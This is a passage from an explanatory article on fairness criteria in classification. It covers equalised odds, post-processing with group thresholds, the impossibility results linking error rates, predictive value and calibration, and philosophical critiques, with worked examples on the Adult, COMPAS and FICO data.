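| | FPR only | 77% | 0 | +19 |
| | FNR only | 77% | +55 | +4 |
| | both | 69% | −1 | +6 |

In the dataset where the gaps in false positive and false negative rates had opposite signs, constraining either gap had the same effect. The two groups in that dataset are identical except that group B's points lie three units higher on one feature. A single boundary for both groups labels too many people in B positive and too few in A, and tilting the boundary corrects both errors at once.

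In the same-sign dataset, closing the FNR gap widened the FPR gap from 25 points to 55. The boundary had to move to classify more of group A's positives as positive, and this also classified many of A's negatives as positive. Closing both gaps reduced accuracy by 11 points.

Knowing each person's group helps when the two gaps have opposite signs, but not when they have the same sign. Zafar and colleagues also tried the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets thresholds by group. On the opposite-sign data, it closed both gaps at 79% accuracy, slightly better than the unconstrained model. On the same-sign data, equalising the FNRs left an FPR gap of 41 points, equalising the FPRs left an FNR gap of 44 points, and equalising both reduced accuracy to 67%.

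### Lowering the women's threshold on Adult

The unconstrained model from Zhang and colleagues has gaps of opposite signs, −6.7 points for the FPR and +8.2 for the FNR. Lowering the women's threshold should therefore shrink both gaps, but they may not reach zero at the same threshold.

Matching the men's FNR would take about 49 more true positives among women, and matching the men's FPR would take about 323 more false positives. Lowering the threshold for women closes both gaps at the same point only if it adds an average of about 323 / 49 = 6.6 false positives for each new true positive.

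The published counts don't include the scores, so they don't reveal the actual ratio. Assume, purely for illustration, that each new true positive brings 3 false ones:

| Women's threshold | Extra true positives | Extra false positives | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | −6.7 | +8.2 |
| Lowered until the FNRs match | 49 | 147 | −3.6 | 0 |
| Lowered further | 64 | 192 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
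| Lowered until the FPRs match | 108 | 323 | 0 | −10 |

The FNR gap closes first. After that, both gaps are negative instead of having opposite signs, so any further narrowing of the FPR gap widens the FNR gap. When the FPRs match, the women's FNR is about 10 points below the men's, a larger gap than the original one and in the other direction. If only the women's threshold can move, the equalised-odds gap never falls below about 2.7 points.

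The actual ratio of false to true positives among the added women is probably below 6.6. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that a quarter of the people with a score of 0.25 are high earners. If the model's scores for women are roughly calibrated, the first women to cross a falling threshold have scores just under 0.5 and add about one false positive for each true positive. The ratio reaches 3 at a score of 0.25 and 6.6 at about 0.13. The threshold would have to fall below 0.13 for the average over all the added women to reach 6.6.

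The same overshoot occurs on COMPAS, the Florida risk-score data. Zafar and colleagues trained a model on this data whose FPR was 18 points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and whose FNR was 30 points lower. Group thresholds that equalised the FNRs reversed the FPR gap, leaving the FPR 6 points lower for black defendants. Thresholds that nearly equalised the FPRs still left the FNR 8 points lower for black defendants.

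Sometimes changing one group's threshold can shrink both gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates one group with a base rate of 50% and another with 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the FPRs are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the FNRs are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 gives it an FPR of 26.9% and an FNR of 26.6%, close to the first group's rates. This works because the two ROC curves pass through almost the same point.

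### What each group's ROC curve allows

Hardt and colleagues worked out exactly which error rates post-processing can reach. The simplest case is a classifier that gives only a yes or a no. A post-processor can then do no more than keep or reverse each prediction with some probability, which may depend on the person's group. On a plot of true positive rate against FPR, every result for a group lies in a quadrilateral with these corners:

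- everyone negative, at (0, 0)
- the original predictions
- the original predictions reversed
- everyone positive, at (1, 1)

Equalised odds requires one point that lies in both groups' quadrilaterals. Finding the common point with the fewest errors is a standard kind of optimisation problem, a linear program with four unknown probabilities.

On the Adult counts, the post-processor gives both groups an FPR of 8.4% and an FNR of 42.2%. It does this by relabelling a random 6% of the women predicted to be low earners (about 300 people) as high earners, and a random 9% of the men predicted to be high earners (about 240 people) as low earners.

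| | FPR | FNR | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, before | 2.5% | 44.9% | 385 |
| Women, after | 8.4% | 42.2% | 653 |
| Men, before | 9.2% | 36.7% | 1,891 |
| Men, after | 8.4% | 42.2% | 2,010 |

Both gaps are now zero on average over the random draws. However, accuracy has fallen from 86.0% to 83.6%, and both groups have more errors than before. Only about 16 of the 300 relabelled women are actually high earners, because the post-processor selects them at random.

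With scores, the post-processor can choose better by starting with the women nearest the threshold. Each group's possible pairs of false and true positive rates then fill the region between its ROC curve and the diagonal, where predictions are no better than chance. If the curve has a dent, randomising between two thresholds fills it in. People above the higher threshold get a positive prediction, people below the lower one get a negative prediction, and those in between get a positive prediction with a fixed probability.

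Equalised odds requires a pair of false positive and true positive rates that every group can achieve. The best equalised-odds classifiers therefore follow whichever group's ROC curve is lower at each false positive rate. As *FROC* (2024) points out, post-processing can't raise that curve.

With the illustrative ratio of 3, the women's curve would reach a true positive rate of 73% at the men's FPR of 9.2%, compared with 63% for men. Matching both rates exactly without changing the men's predictions would put women at a point below their curve, with 374 true positives and 443 false positives. An ordinary threshold could find the same number of high-earning women with only 267 false positives, so the other 176 women would be mislabelled solely to make the FPRs match.

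Equality of opportunity is easier to meet, because the two points need only be at the same height on the plot. If the curves are continuous, a fixed threshold for each group is enough, so nobody's prediction depends on chance. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) shows that, if the scores are the true probabilities and vary continuously, the most accurate classifier that closes either gap alone uses one fixed threshold per group.

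Recent methods still build on this geometry. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) estimates each group's region from data and chooses error rates within it, again randomising thresholds where necessary.

### When post-processing is close to the best possible

Hardt and colleagues proved that a model trained with fairness in mind can't do better than one corrected afterwards if the original score is ideal, meaning that it equals the true probability of a positive label given all the recorded attributes, including group membership. Once that probability is known, the other attributes give no further information about the label. A post-processor that uses only the score and the group can therefore reproduce the error rates of any classifier that uses all the attributes, including those of the best equalised-odds classifier.

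No real model has the ideal score, so they also proved an approximate version. It uses the share of people who score above a threshold within each of the four combinations of group and true label. The largest difference in this share between the real and ideal scores, across all thresholds and combinations, is d. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the best post-processed classifier has an average loss at most 2√2 × d above the optimum. If d were one percentage point, post-processing would give up at most about 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. Nobody can calculate d for Adult because the true probabilities are unknown.

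Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed how badly post-processing can perform when the starting model is not ideal. In their example, half of all people have a positive label, and a model can use two yes-or-no attributes, the sensitive attribute A and another attribute X. A matches the true label 90% of the time, X matches it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

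The most accurate yes-or-no classifier copies A and ignores X, because A predicts the outcome better whenever the two disagree. It labels everyone in one group positive and everyone in the other negative. A post-processor that receives only these predictions and each person's group can't distinguish between people in the same group. To equalise the error rates, it must give everyone the same chance of a positive prediction, so it is wrong half the time. A classifier that copied X would satisfy equalised odds and be wrong only 20% of the time.

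This doesn't contradict Hardt and colleagues, because their result requires the true probabilities. In this example they are:

| | X positive | X negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group with A positive | 97% | 69% |
| Group with A negative | 31% | 3% |

A threshold of 80% for the upper group and 20% for the lower group reproduces X exactly. Thresholding both groups at 50% discarded the information needed to do this.

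Keeping the scores doesn't always help. In another version of the example, a linear model is limited to one attribute, as can happen when a researcher wants a simple model. The best such model again uses A, so everyone in a group has the same score and post-processing can do no better than predicting 0.5 for everyone. Its mean squared error is then 0.25, compared with at most 0.16 for a model based on X.

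Woodworth and colleagues concluded that training itself should account for fairness. They proposed training under an approximate constraint and then post-processing with fresh data. But they also argued that the training step is computationally intractable in general, and suggested a looser criterion for practical use.

They also proved that if a classifier has an equalised-odds gap of α, post-processing can remove the gap while raising the error rate by at most α. This works because post-processing can always give both groups the higher of the two FPRs and the higher of the two FNRs. For the Adult model, that limit is 8.2 points, and the calculation above raised the error rate by only 2.4. In the counterexample, the gap is 100 points, so the limit doesn't restrict the increase in error.

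Exact equality is usually unattainable on a finite sample. Adult's test file has 4,831 low-earning women and 7,604 low-earning men. These numbers have no common factor greater than 1, so without randomisation the two measured FPRs can be equal only at 0% or 100%. Woodworth and colleagues therefore define an approximate criterion, which requires each gap to be no larger than a chosen limit.

### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

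The Adult model's PPVs are almost the same, 73.0% for women and 74.7% for men. Equalising the error rates would widen this gap, because an identity links PPV and the error rates to each group's base rate.

To derive it, take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier has p × (1 − FNR) × N true positives and (1 − p) × FPR × N false positives. By the definition of PPV, the number of false positives per true positive is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

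(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

On the Adult counts, p/(1 − p) is the number of high earners divided by the number of low earners:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 590 / 4,831 = 0.122 | 120 / 325 = 0.369 | 0.551 | 0.025 |
| Men | 3,256 / 7,604 = 0.428 | 697 / 2,062 = 0.338 | 0.633 | 0.092 |

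The men's FPR is 3.7 times the women's, and the first column alone accounts for a factor of 3.5. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal, except in extreme cases such as a classifier with no false positives.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a public dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

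The identity also implies that, at the men's error rates, the women's PPV on Adult would fall from 73% to 46% (374 of 817 positive predictions), so more than half of the women predicted to be high earners would not actually be high earners. In the simulation with base rates of 50% and 30%, lowering the second group's threshold to match the error rates cuts its PPV from 68.5% to about 54%, compared with 73.1% for the first group.

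A partial compromise is possible. If the women's FNR matched the men's but their FPR stayed 5 points lower, the women's PPV would be about 65%, leaving a PPV gap of 10 points instead of 29. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) defends such compromises and cites a study of 18 real datasets that found many models approximately fair by several incompatible criteria at once. The tolerance needed to meet such criteria together depends on the groups' base rates, which differ by nearly a factor of three in Adult.

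The identity treats base rates as fixed, which is reasonable for a 1994 survey. They could change if people responded to a classifier, for example by deciding whether to comply with a rule it helps enforce. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal PPVs can then both hold, because the classifier can be designed to equalise the groups' base rates. If complying is systematically harder for one group, this requires different rewards or penalties for the two groups.

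### The same conflict for calibrated scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within each group
- the same average score for truly negative people in every group
- the same average score for truly positive people in every group

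The last two conditions correspond to equal FPRs and equal FNRs. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the attributes allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, though that score is not very informative.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a simpler proof. Consider 100 people with a calibrated score of 0.25. The 75 who are truly negative each have a score 0.25 too high, for a total of 18.75. The 25 who are truly positive each have a score 0.75 too low, which also totals 18.75. The totals match at every score, so they match for the whole group:

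number of negatives × their average score = number of positives × their average shortfall from 1

For women in Adult's test file, the high earners' average shortfall must therefore be 4,831 / 590 = 8.2 times the low earners' average score. For men it must be 7,604 / 3,256 = 2.3 times. If high earners in both groups had an average shortfall of 0.35, the average score would be 0.15 for low-earning men and 0.04 for low-earning women. Because the multipliers differ, men and women can have the same average shortfall and the same average score only if both averages are zero, which means perfect prediction.

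Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Stewart and colleagues showed in 2024 that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

Calibration reverses the rule about signs. Moving a threshold raises one error rate and lowers the other, but by the equation above, a calibrated group's two average errors rise and fall in proportion. If women have the higher average shortfall and men have the higher average score among low earners, narrowing one difference immediately widens the other.

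Pleiss and colleagues demonstrated this on Adult. They wanted high-earning women and men to have the same average shortfall, as a recruiter might to avoid underestimating women's salaries, while keeping the scores calibrated. They assumed they couldn't improve the scores for women, who had the larger shortfall, so they made the men's scores worse by replacing a random share of them with the men's base rate. The scores stay calibrated and the shortfalls match, but low-earning men's scores rise on average, which widens the gap that corresponds to the FPR.

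They proved that no calibrated alternative would do better under the same assumption, but they were unhappy with the result because the method withholds useful information from randomly chosen people. On the same data, Hardt's method approximately matched both average errors but did not preserve calibration. They advised choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

### How much accuracy equalised odds must cost

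The results so far show how particular models lose accuracy. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derived an upper limit that applies to every classifier. It depends on D, the largest difference between the true positive rate and the FPR that any classifier could achieve. On a plot of the best possible ROC curve, D is the curve's greatest height above the diagonal. If the overall base rate p is below 50%, then

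accuracy ≤ (1 − p) + p × D

1 − p is the accuracy of classifying everyone as negative, and p × D is the most that a better classifier could add. Under exact equalised odds, both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The difference between these two rates can't exceed the smaller of the groups' values of D, so the group that is harder to classify sets the limit. If the criterion allows a gap of ε, the limit rises in proportion to ε until it reaches the unconstrained limit.

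Zhong and Tandon divided the people in Adult by race (white and non-white), not by sex. They estimated D at 0.650 overall, 0.600 for white people and 0.551 for non-white people. With a base rate of 24.5%, exact equalised odds limits accuracy to 0.755 + 0.245 × 0.551 = 89.0%.

| Largest gap allowed | Upper limit on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 91.4% |
| 5 points | 90.9% |
| 0 | 89.0% |

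Allowing a gap of 5 points recovers most of the difference. But the limits are only estimates, because nobody knows the true D. Zhong and Tandon estimated it with a small neural network, using a method that tends to underestimate it when the network is too simple, so the true limits could be higher.

The formula also gives a loose bound when one class is much larger than the other, as in Adult. An unconstrained model typically reaches about 85% or 86% accuracy on Adult, which is already below the 89.0% limit for exact equalised odds. The bound therefore doesn't prove that such a model must lose any accuracy to equalise its error rates by race, and it gives no figure for sex.

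*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives the form of the best achievable classifier under equalised odds for any number of groups. This classifier adds two corrections to the ordinary decision rule, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy from data in which each person has a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. Its exact thresholds cover demographic parity and equality of opportunity, which each involve one equation, whereas equalised odds involves two.

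## What an error-rate gap says about fairness

The unconstrained model that Zhang and colleagues trained misses 44.9% of the high-earning women in Adult's test file and 36.7% of the high-earning men. People who call such a difference unfair usually rely on an argument like this:

1. People with the same true outcome have an equal claim to a correct classification, whatever their group.
2. A wrong classification costs the person something.
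3. That cost should not fall more often on one group than on another with the same claim.

Under equalised odds, people with the same true outcome should face the same error rate in every group. The reasoning resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea of equality of opportunity, which Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, treat as a foundation for many fairness metrics.

The first premise determines which people the comparison includes. The model's false negatives amount to 4.9% of all women (265 of 5,421) and 11.0% of all men (1,194 of 10,860), so they are more common among men overall. They are more common among women only when the comparison is limited to high earners. Defenders of equalised odds have to hold that this is the right comparison because only high earners have a claim to the high-earner label.

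The argument also needs reliable labels. Zafar and colleagues warn that if the labels are past human decisions, such as whom a manager hired, nobody can tell which of them were mistakes. A "false negative" then means only that the model disagreed with the manager. Adult is better in this respect because its label records income rather than someone's judgement. But if an employer paid a woman $45,000 for work that earned a man $55,000, her true label would be negative. A model that predicted a low income for her would be correct, so the underpayment would not show up in any error rate.

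Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalised odds gives lenders an incentive to predict better. When a lender predicts badly for one group, the harm usually falls on reliable applicants from that group. Under equalised odds, the lender loses profit too, because the group that is hardest to classify limits how well it can classify everyone else. They illustrated this with FICO credit scores for four racial groups, assuming that a loan to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would repay. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equality of opportunity 92.8% and equalised odds 80.2%. A lender bound by equalised odds could recover some of the lost profit by finding better information about the groups it predicts badly.

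### One standard, different error rates

The best-known objection is that error rates can differ even when a decision maker holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from the costs of the two mistakes. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is best to predict positive whenever a person's probability of being positive exceeds

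cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

In the FICO example this gives a threshold of 82%. If the two mistakes have equal weight, the threshold is 50%. As long as the weights are the same for everybody, the threshold is too, and two people with equal probabilities get equal treatment.

Error rates also depend on how many people in each group have probabilities far from the threshold. The invented example below has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with accurate probabilities and the same 50% threshold for both groups.

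| Chance of being a high earner | Prediction | Women | High earners among them | Men | High earners among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | high earner | 80 | 60 | 240 | 180 |
| 25% | low earner | 120 | 30 | 360 | 90 |
| 2.5% | low earner | 800 | 20 | 400 | 10 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 110 | 1,000 | 280 |

The FPR is 2.2% for women (20 of 890) and 8.3% for men (60 of 720). The FNR is 45% for women (50 of 110) and 36% for men (100 of 280). The PPV is 75% for both sexes. All these figures are close to the real model's. Men have the higher FPR here because three times as many men as women have a 75% chance of being high earners, and a quarter of those men turn out to be low earners. The FPR is also divided by the number of low earners, and there are fewer low-earning men than women. Men's higher FPR on Adult could have arisen in the same way, though Zhang's published counts don't include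 the scores needed to confirm it.

Adding easy cases changes the rates too. Suppose another 1,000 women join the table, all certain to be low earners, and the model labels them correctly. The women's FPR halves to 1.1% (20 of 1,890), although the model treats each of the original women as before. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of prosecutors charging more black people with minor drug offences. If judges released these low-risk defendants before trial, the FPR for black defendants would improve by falling, even though the policy would arguably have hurt black people.

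When Barry Becker built Adult, he kept everyone who worked at least one hour a week. A minimum of 30 hours would have removed many people whose low incomes are easy to predict, and would probably have raised the false positive rate most in the group that had more of them.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns the standard applied at the margin, but error rates also count people well away from it. A recent result suggests that the problem is common. In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) extends the impossibility theorems and proves that groups with different base rates must have different FPRs and FNRs if two conditions hold. The share of positives must rise with the score in the same way for both groups, and higher scores must be relatively more common in one group than in the other. The invented table meets both conditions.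 Camp also derives minimum sizes for the gaps.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that forcing the rates to match can hurt both groups. In the Florida data on defendants, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose the right policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalise the FPRs then raises the threshold to 31% for black defendants and lowers it to 17% for white defendants. (The paper attaches these figures to the opposite groups, but its argument only makes sense this way round.) Judges would detain white defendants whose risk is too low to justify it and release black defendants with a risk of 28%. If most victims of violence know their attacker, black communities would suffer most of the crimes resulting from those releases.

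They also dispute the incentive argument. Their risk model was about equally good for both groups, but the FPR was much higher for black defendants. The chance that a random reoffender scored higher than a random non-reoffender was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. The FPR for black defendants fell, and it matched that of white defendants when the 0.76 had dropped to 0.57, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A rule about FPRs alone could therefore reward a developer for discarding information.

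Equalised odds is harder to cheat in this way, because near-random scores would miss far more of the black defendants who go on to reoffend, and the false negative rates would no longer match. The incentive argument therefore holds only if both error rates must match.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also assume accurate probabilities based on all the useful information. In their example of what can happen without these, a bank ignores applicants' incomes and credit histories, scores them only by neighbourhood, and applies the same threshold to everyone. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still refuse nearly all black applicants who live in neighbourhoods with many defaults, including those who would repay. This resembles redlining, which is illegal in American banking. A comparison of FNRs would show that the bank turns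 away a far larger share of reliable black applicants than of reliable white ones. This gap would not prove discrimination, since a difference in base rates could also produce it, but a check of calibration alone would show no problem.

### Coins and rooms

Error rates can differ between groups for reasons other than unequal base rates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads for each coin whose labelled chance is above 50%, regardless of the room. No other method could predict the results better.

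| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FPR | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| FNR | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

(The counts assume that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.) The base rates are equal, yet both error rates are higher in room B, where more of the coins have close to a 50% chance of heads. Hedden checks 11 statistical criteria from the literature and finds that this predictor violates all except calibration. Since the predictor treats nobody differently because of their room, Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

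One reply is that a prediction about a coin can't be unfair because no decision depends on it. Hedden answers that this concedes the point, since a fair predictor has still violated the criteria. If decisions make unequal rates unfair, the unfairness lies in the decisions. One could also add prizes for correct predictions to the example without making it unfair to either room.

Another reply, *People are not coins*, accepts the example and agrees that equal error rates are not necessary for every automated system, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But the paper argues that Hedden's reasoning doesn't apply to most systems in use today, and that equal error rates might still be necessary for some of them.

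Hedden acknowledges several of the differences. People are assigned to rooms at random, and the room doesn't affect their coins, whereas sex affects people's occupations, hours and pay. Adult also doesn't record anyone's true probability. A model estimates it from 14 recorded attributes, and other attributes would give other estimates. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it doesn't show whether they are unfair when the groups have a history.

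Some critics also object to keeping calibration as the only statistical test of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we don't consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias in ordinary hiring, so it is hard to see why we should for algorithms.

### The student in the wrong section

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes the case against equal FPRs with a fallible teacher who grades two sections of a course. Each paper truly deserves an A or a B, and in both sections 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. Counting a B as the positive prediction gives these results:

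| | True A papers | True B papers | Bs given | Wrong Bs | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| Section 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has been unlucky but has no complaint about his section, because the same teacher would have graded him by the same procedure in section 1. Long's argument runs as follows:

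- A higher FPR in your group gives you no reason to wish you were in the other group.
- If a difference gives you no such reason, you have no fairness complaint based on it.
- If nobody in a group has such a complaint, the difference doesn't make the procedure unfair to the group.

In a variation, the teacher grades section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, of which 3 are wrong. Section 1 still has the lower false positive rate, at 15%, but Filbert should now prefer section 2.

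Long also points out that equal FPRs would require the teacher to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1, and neither seems fairer. Or suppose a city gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. If black defendants have a higher base rate of rearrest, equal FPRs would require a higher threshold for them, so the city would pay white defendants and refuse black defendants at the same risk.

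Long suggests that the criterion seems so much like equality of opportunity because people are thinking of a different case. If organisers know that 150 people are all eligible for a trip and must leave out 30, everyone should have the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. But a lender or a judge doesn't know who is eligible, and can only treat people fairly in light of the evidence.

The first step of Long's argument depends on why the FPRs differ. They would be equal if the teacher mistook every true A paper for a B with the same probability. They can differ because more of section 2's A papers are borderline, in which case Filbert's paper would have received the same grade in either section. They can also differ because the teacher expects less of section 2 and marks its papers down, which would give Filbert a good reason to wish he were in section 1. Long's example rules out this second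 cause because the teacher uses the same procedure for both sections.

Zhang's model uses sex as an attribute, so it may give a woman a lower score than a man with the same job, hours and schooling. If it does, a high-earning woman whom the model wrongly classifies as a low earner has reason to object that it would have scored her higher as a man. Her complaint is about the model's use of sex, which the size of the gap in false negative rates doesn't measure.

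### Hellman's defence of a ratio

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a more limited use of error rates. Any decision maker has to weigh false positives against false negatives. Airport security staff search many harmless passengers to avoid missing one terrorist, while the traditional maxim for criminal courts is that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent person suffers. It would plainly be discrimination to require proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a balance of probabilities for black defendants. Hellman argues that trading false positives against false negatives at a different rate for each race is a form of the same wrong. She therefore compares the ratio of FPR to FNR between groups, and calls equality of this ratio error ratio parity. It is weaker than equalised odds because groups can have the same ratio but different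 error rates, such as an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20% in one group and 10% and 40% in another.

On Adult the ratio is 0.06 for women and 0.25 for men. By Hellman's reasoning, this could mean that the model weighs false positives more heavily for women than for men. But the invented table has almost the same ratios, 0.05 and 0.23, with a single threshold that gives each kind of mistake the same weight for everyone. Hellman concedes the general point to Corbett-Davies and Goel. The two mistakes should trade off equally for people when the evidence about them is the same, whereas error rates average over everyone in a group.

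For Hellman, an unequal ratio is not in itself unfair, but it is a reason to look for unfairness in two places. One is the data. Arrest records, for example, reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. The other is what she calls compounding injustice. If black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and a model uses early leaving to predict risk, then the first injustice becomes the basis for a second, even if the data are accurate. These worries are stronger for groups with a history of mistreatment, so Hellman would not react in the same way to a gap between two random groups.

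She proposes two remedies, neither of which matches the rates directly. One is to make mistakes less harmful, for instance by offering people with high risk scores support instead of detention. The other is to make fewer mistakes, by letting a model use race or sex to decide which other attributes are informative. She argues that US law leaves room for this, but not for a different cut-off for each race. If she is right, the law would bar Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds when the groups are racial.

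### What a mistake on Adult would cost

Nobody's loan or job depends on what a model predicts about people who answered a survey in 1994. The second premise, that an error harms the person, is therefore false of Adult as researchers use it. The moral argument applies only if we imagine a use for the predictions, and that use determines which errors do harm.

| Use of the prediction | High earner labelled low (false negative) | Low earner labelled high (false positive) |
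|---|---|---|
| Lending to high earners | Refused, or charged more: 44.9% of high-earning women, 36.7% of high-earning men | Gets a loan that may be unaffordable: 2.5% of low-earning women, 9.2% of low-earning men |
| Aid for low earners | Gets aid meant for others: same rates | Refused aid: same rates |

In lending, a false negative clearly hurts the applicant. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, note that an unfair system may refuse deserving applicants or charge them so much interest that they become likely to default. Zafar and colleagues therefore suggest equalising FNRs for loans and FPRs for pretrial detention, where a false positive jails someone who would not have reoffended. By that standard, the gap that matters in lending is the 8.2-point FNR gap, which disadvantages women.

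The harm from a false positive is less clear. A low earner who gets a loan and repays it has gained, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that one who defaults faces fees, penalties and worse credit in future. Adult records income and not repayment, so it can't distinguish the two. Men's higher FPR could therefore mean that men on low incomes benefit from easier credit, or that the lender draws more of them into debt.

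If an agency used the same predictions to distribute aid, the harm would shift to men, who have the higher false positive rate, even though the confusion matrices would be identical to the lender's.

Even in lending, equal error rates would not guarantee equal harm. A refusal may do more damage to someone with no savings, and Long accepts that such differences can justify different thresholds for different groups. The size of the adjustment would then depend on how much harm each mistake does, which error rates don't measure. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues more broadly that most definitions of bias reflect the decision maker's interests, such as profit. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. Adult alone can't support such a study because it contains no decisions.

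### Equality by making one group worse off

An error-rate gap can close because the model makes fewer errors on the worse-off group or more errors on the better-off group. On Zhang's counts, the false negative rates would match if the model correctly classified 49 more high-earning women. They would also match if it misclassified another 268 high-earning men, which would help no woman.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second route levelling down. They describe an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. Its designers first relabel the least certain "low risk" black patients as "high risk", which finds more cancers but also leads to unnecessary scans. They stop when further false alarms would be unacceptable, though a gap remains. They can still close it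 by relabelling some white patients as low risk, which makes the system miss more cancers among white patients without helping black patients.

Levelling down is a natural result of how researchers choose models. Two groups' FNRs can be equal at any level from zero to 100%, so researchers pick the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing predictions reduces accuracy least for the people the model is least sure about, and both groups contain such people. The most accurate solution therefore usually raises one group's FNR and lowers the other's until they are equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern on Adult as well, using a standard fairness toolkit.

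Mittelstadt and colleagues restrict the levelling-down objection to losses that do nothing for the other group. If a bank has money for only 100 loans, giving one to a woman instead of a man is redistribution, which people may defend or attack on other grounds. Someone who values equality for its own sake could also accept some levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider such defences and conclude that they rarely succeed in practice, partly because researchers don't measure the benefits that would have to outweigh the harm. Another defence is Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument, that a constraint which worsens a model's performance pushes the developer to build a better one. But the worse performance also harms patients whose cancers the system misses in the meantime.

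Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum standard for every group. On Adult, a rule that no group's FNR may exceed 36.7% would require the model to find 49 more high-earning women. This would produce more false positives among women and leave the predictions for men unchanged. Someone would still have to choose the minimum standard and decide how many more false positives to accept to meet it.

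### A warning sign or a training target

Mittelstadt and colleagues regard the gap as a useful warning that a system may be harming groups in different ways, but they object to using it to choose models. Hellman, Hedden and Long also accept that unequal error rates can be evidence of a problem elsewhere. Corbett-Davies and Goel are more sceptical, because a higher false positive rate may mean that a group faces a lower threshold or only that it has a higher base rate.

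In the Adult data, men are almost three times as likely as women to be high earners, so some gap in error rates is expected and is only weak evidence of unfairness. A more informative check would compare women and men with the same score. If 60% of the women who score 0.5 are high earners but only 50% of the men are, the model is underestimating women. Another check would change each person's recorded sex, with "husband" or "wife" changed to match, and see whether the prediction changes.

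The gap has a different weakness as a training target, because a model can bring it to zero without fixing whatever caused it. The post-processor applied earlier to Zhang's counts closed both gaps by relabelling people at random, which left both groups with more errors. This would look like a complete success in a table that lists only the final gap. Publishing each group's FPR and FNR before and after training takes eight numbers and shows readers how each group's error rates changed.

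## How authors compare their own methods on Adult

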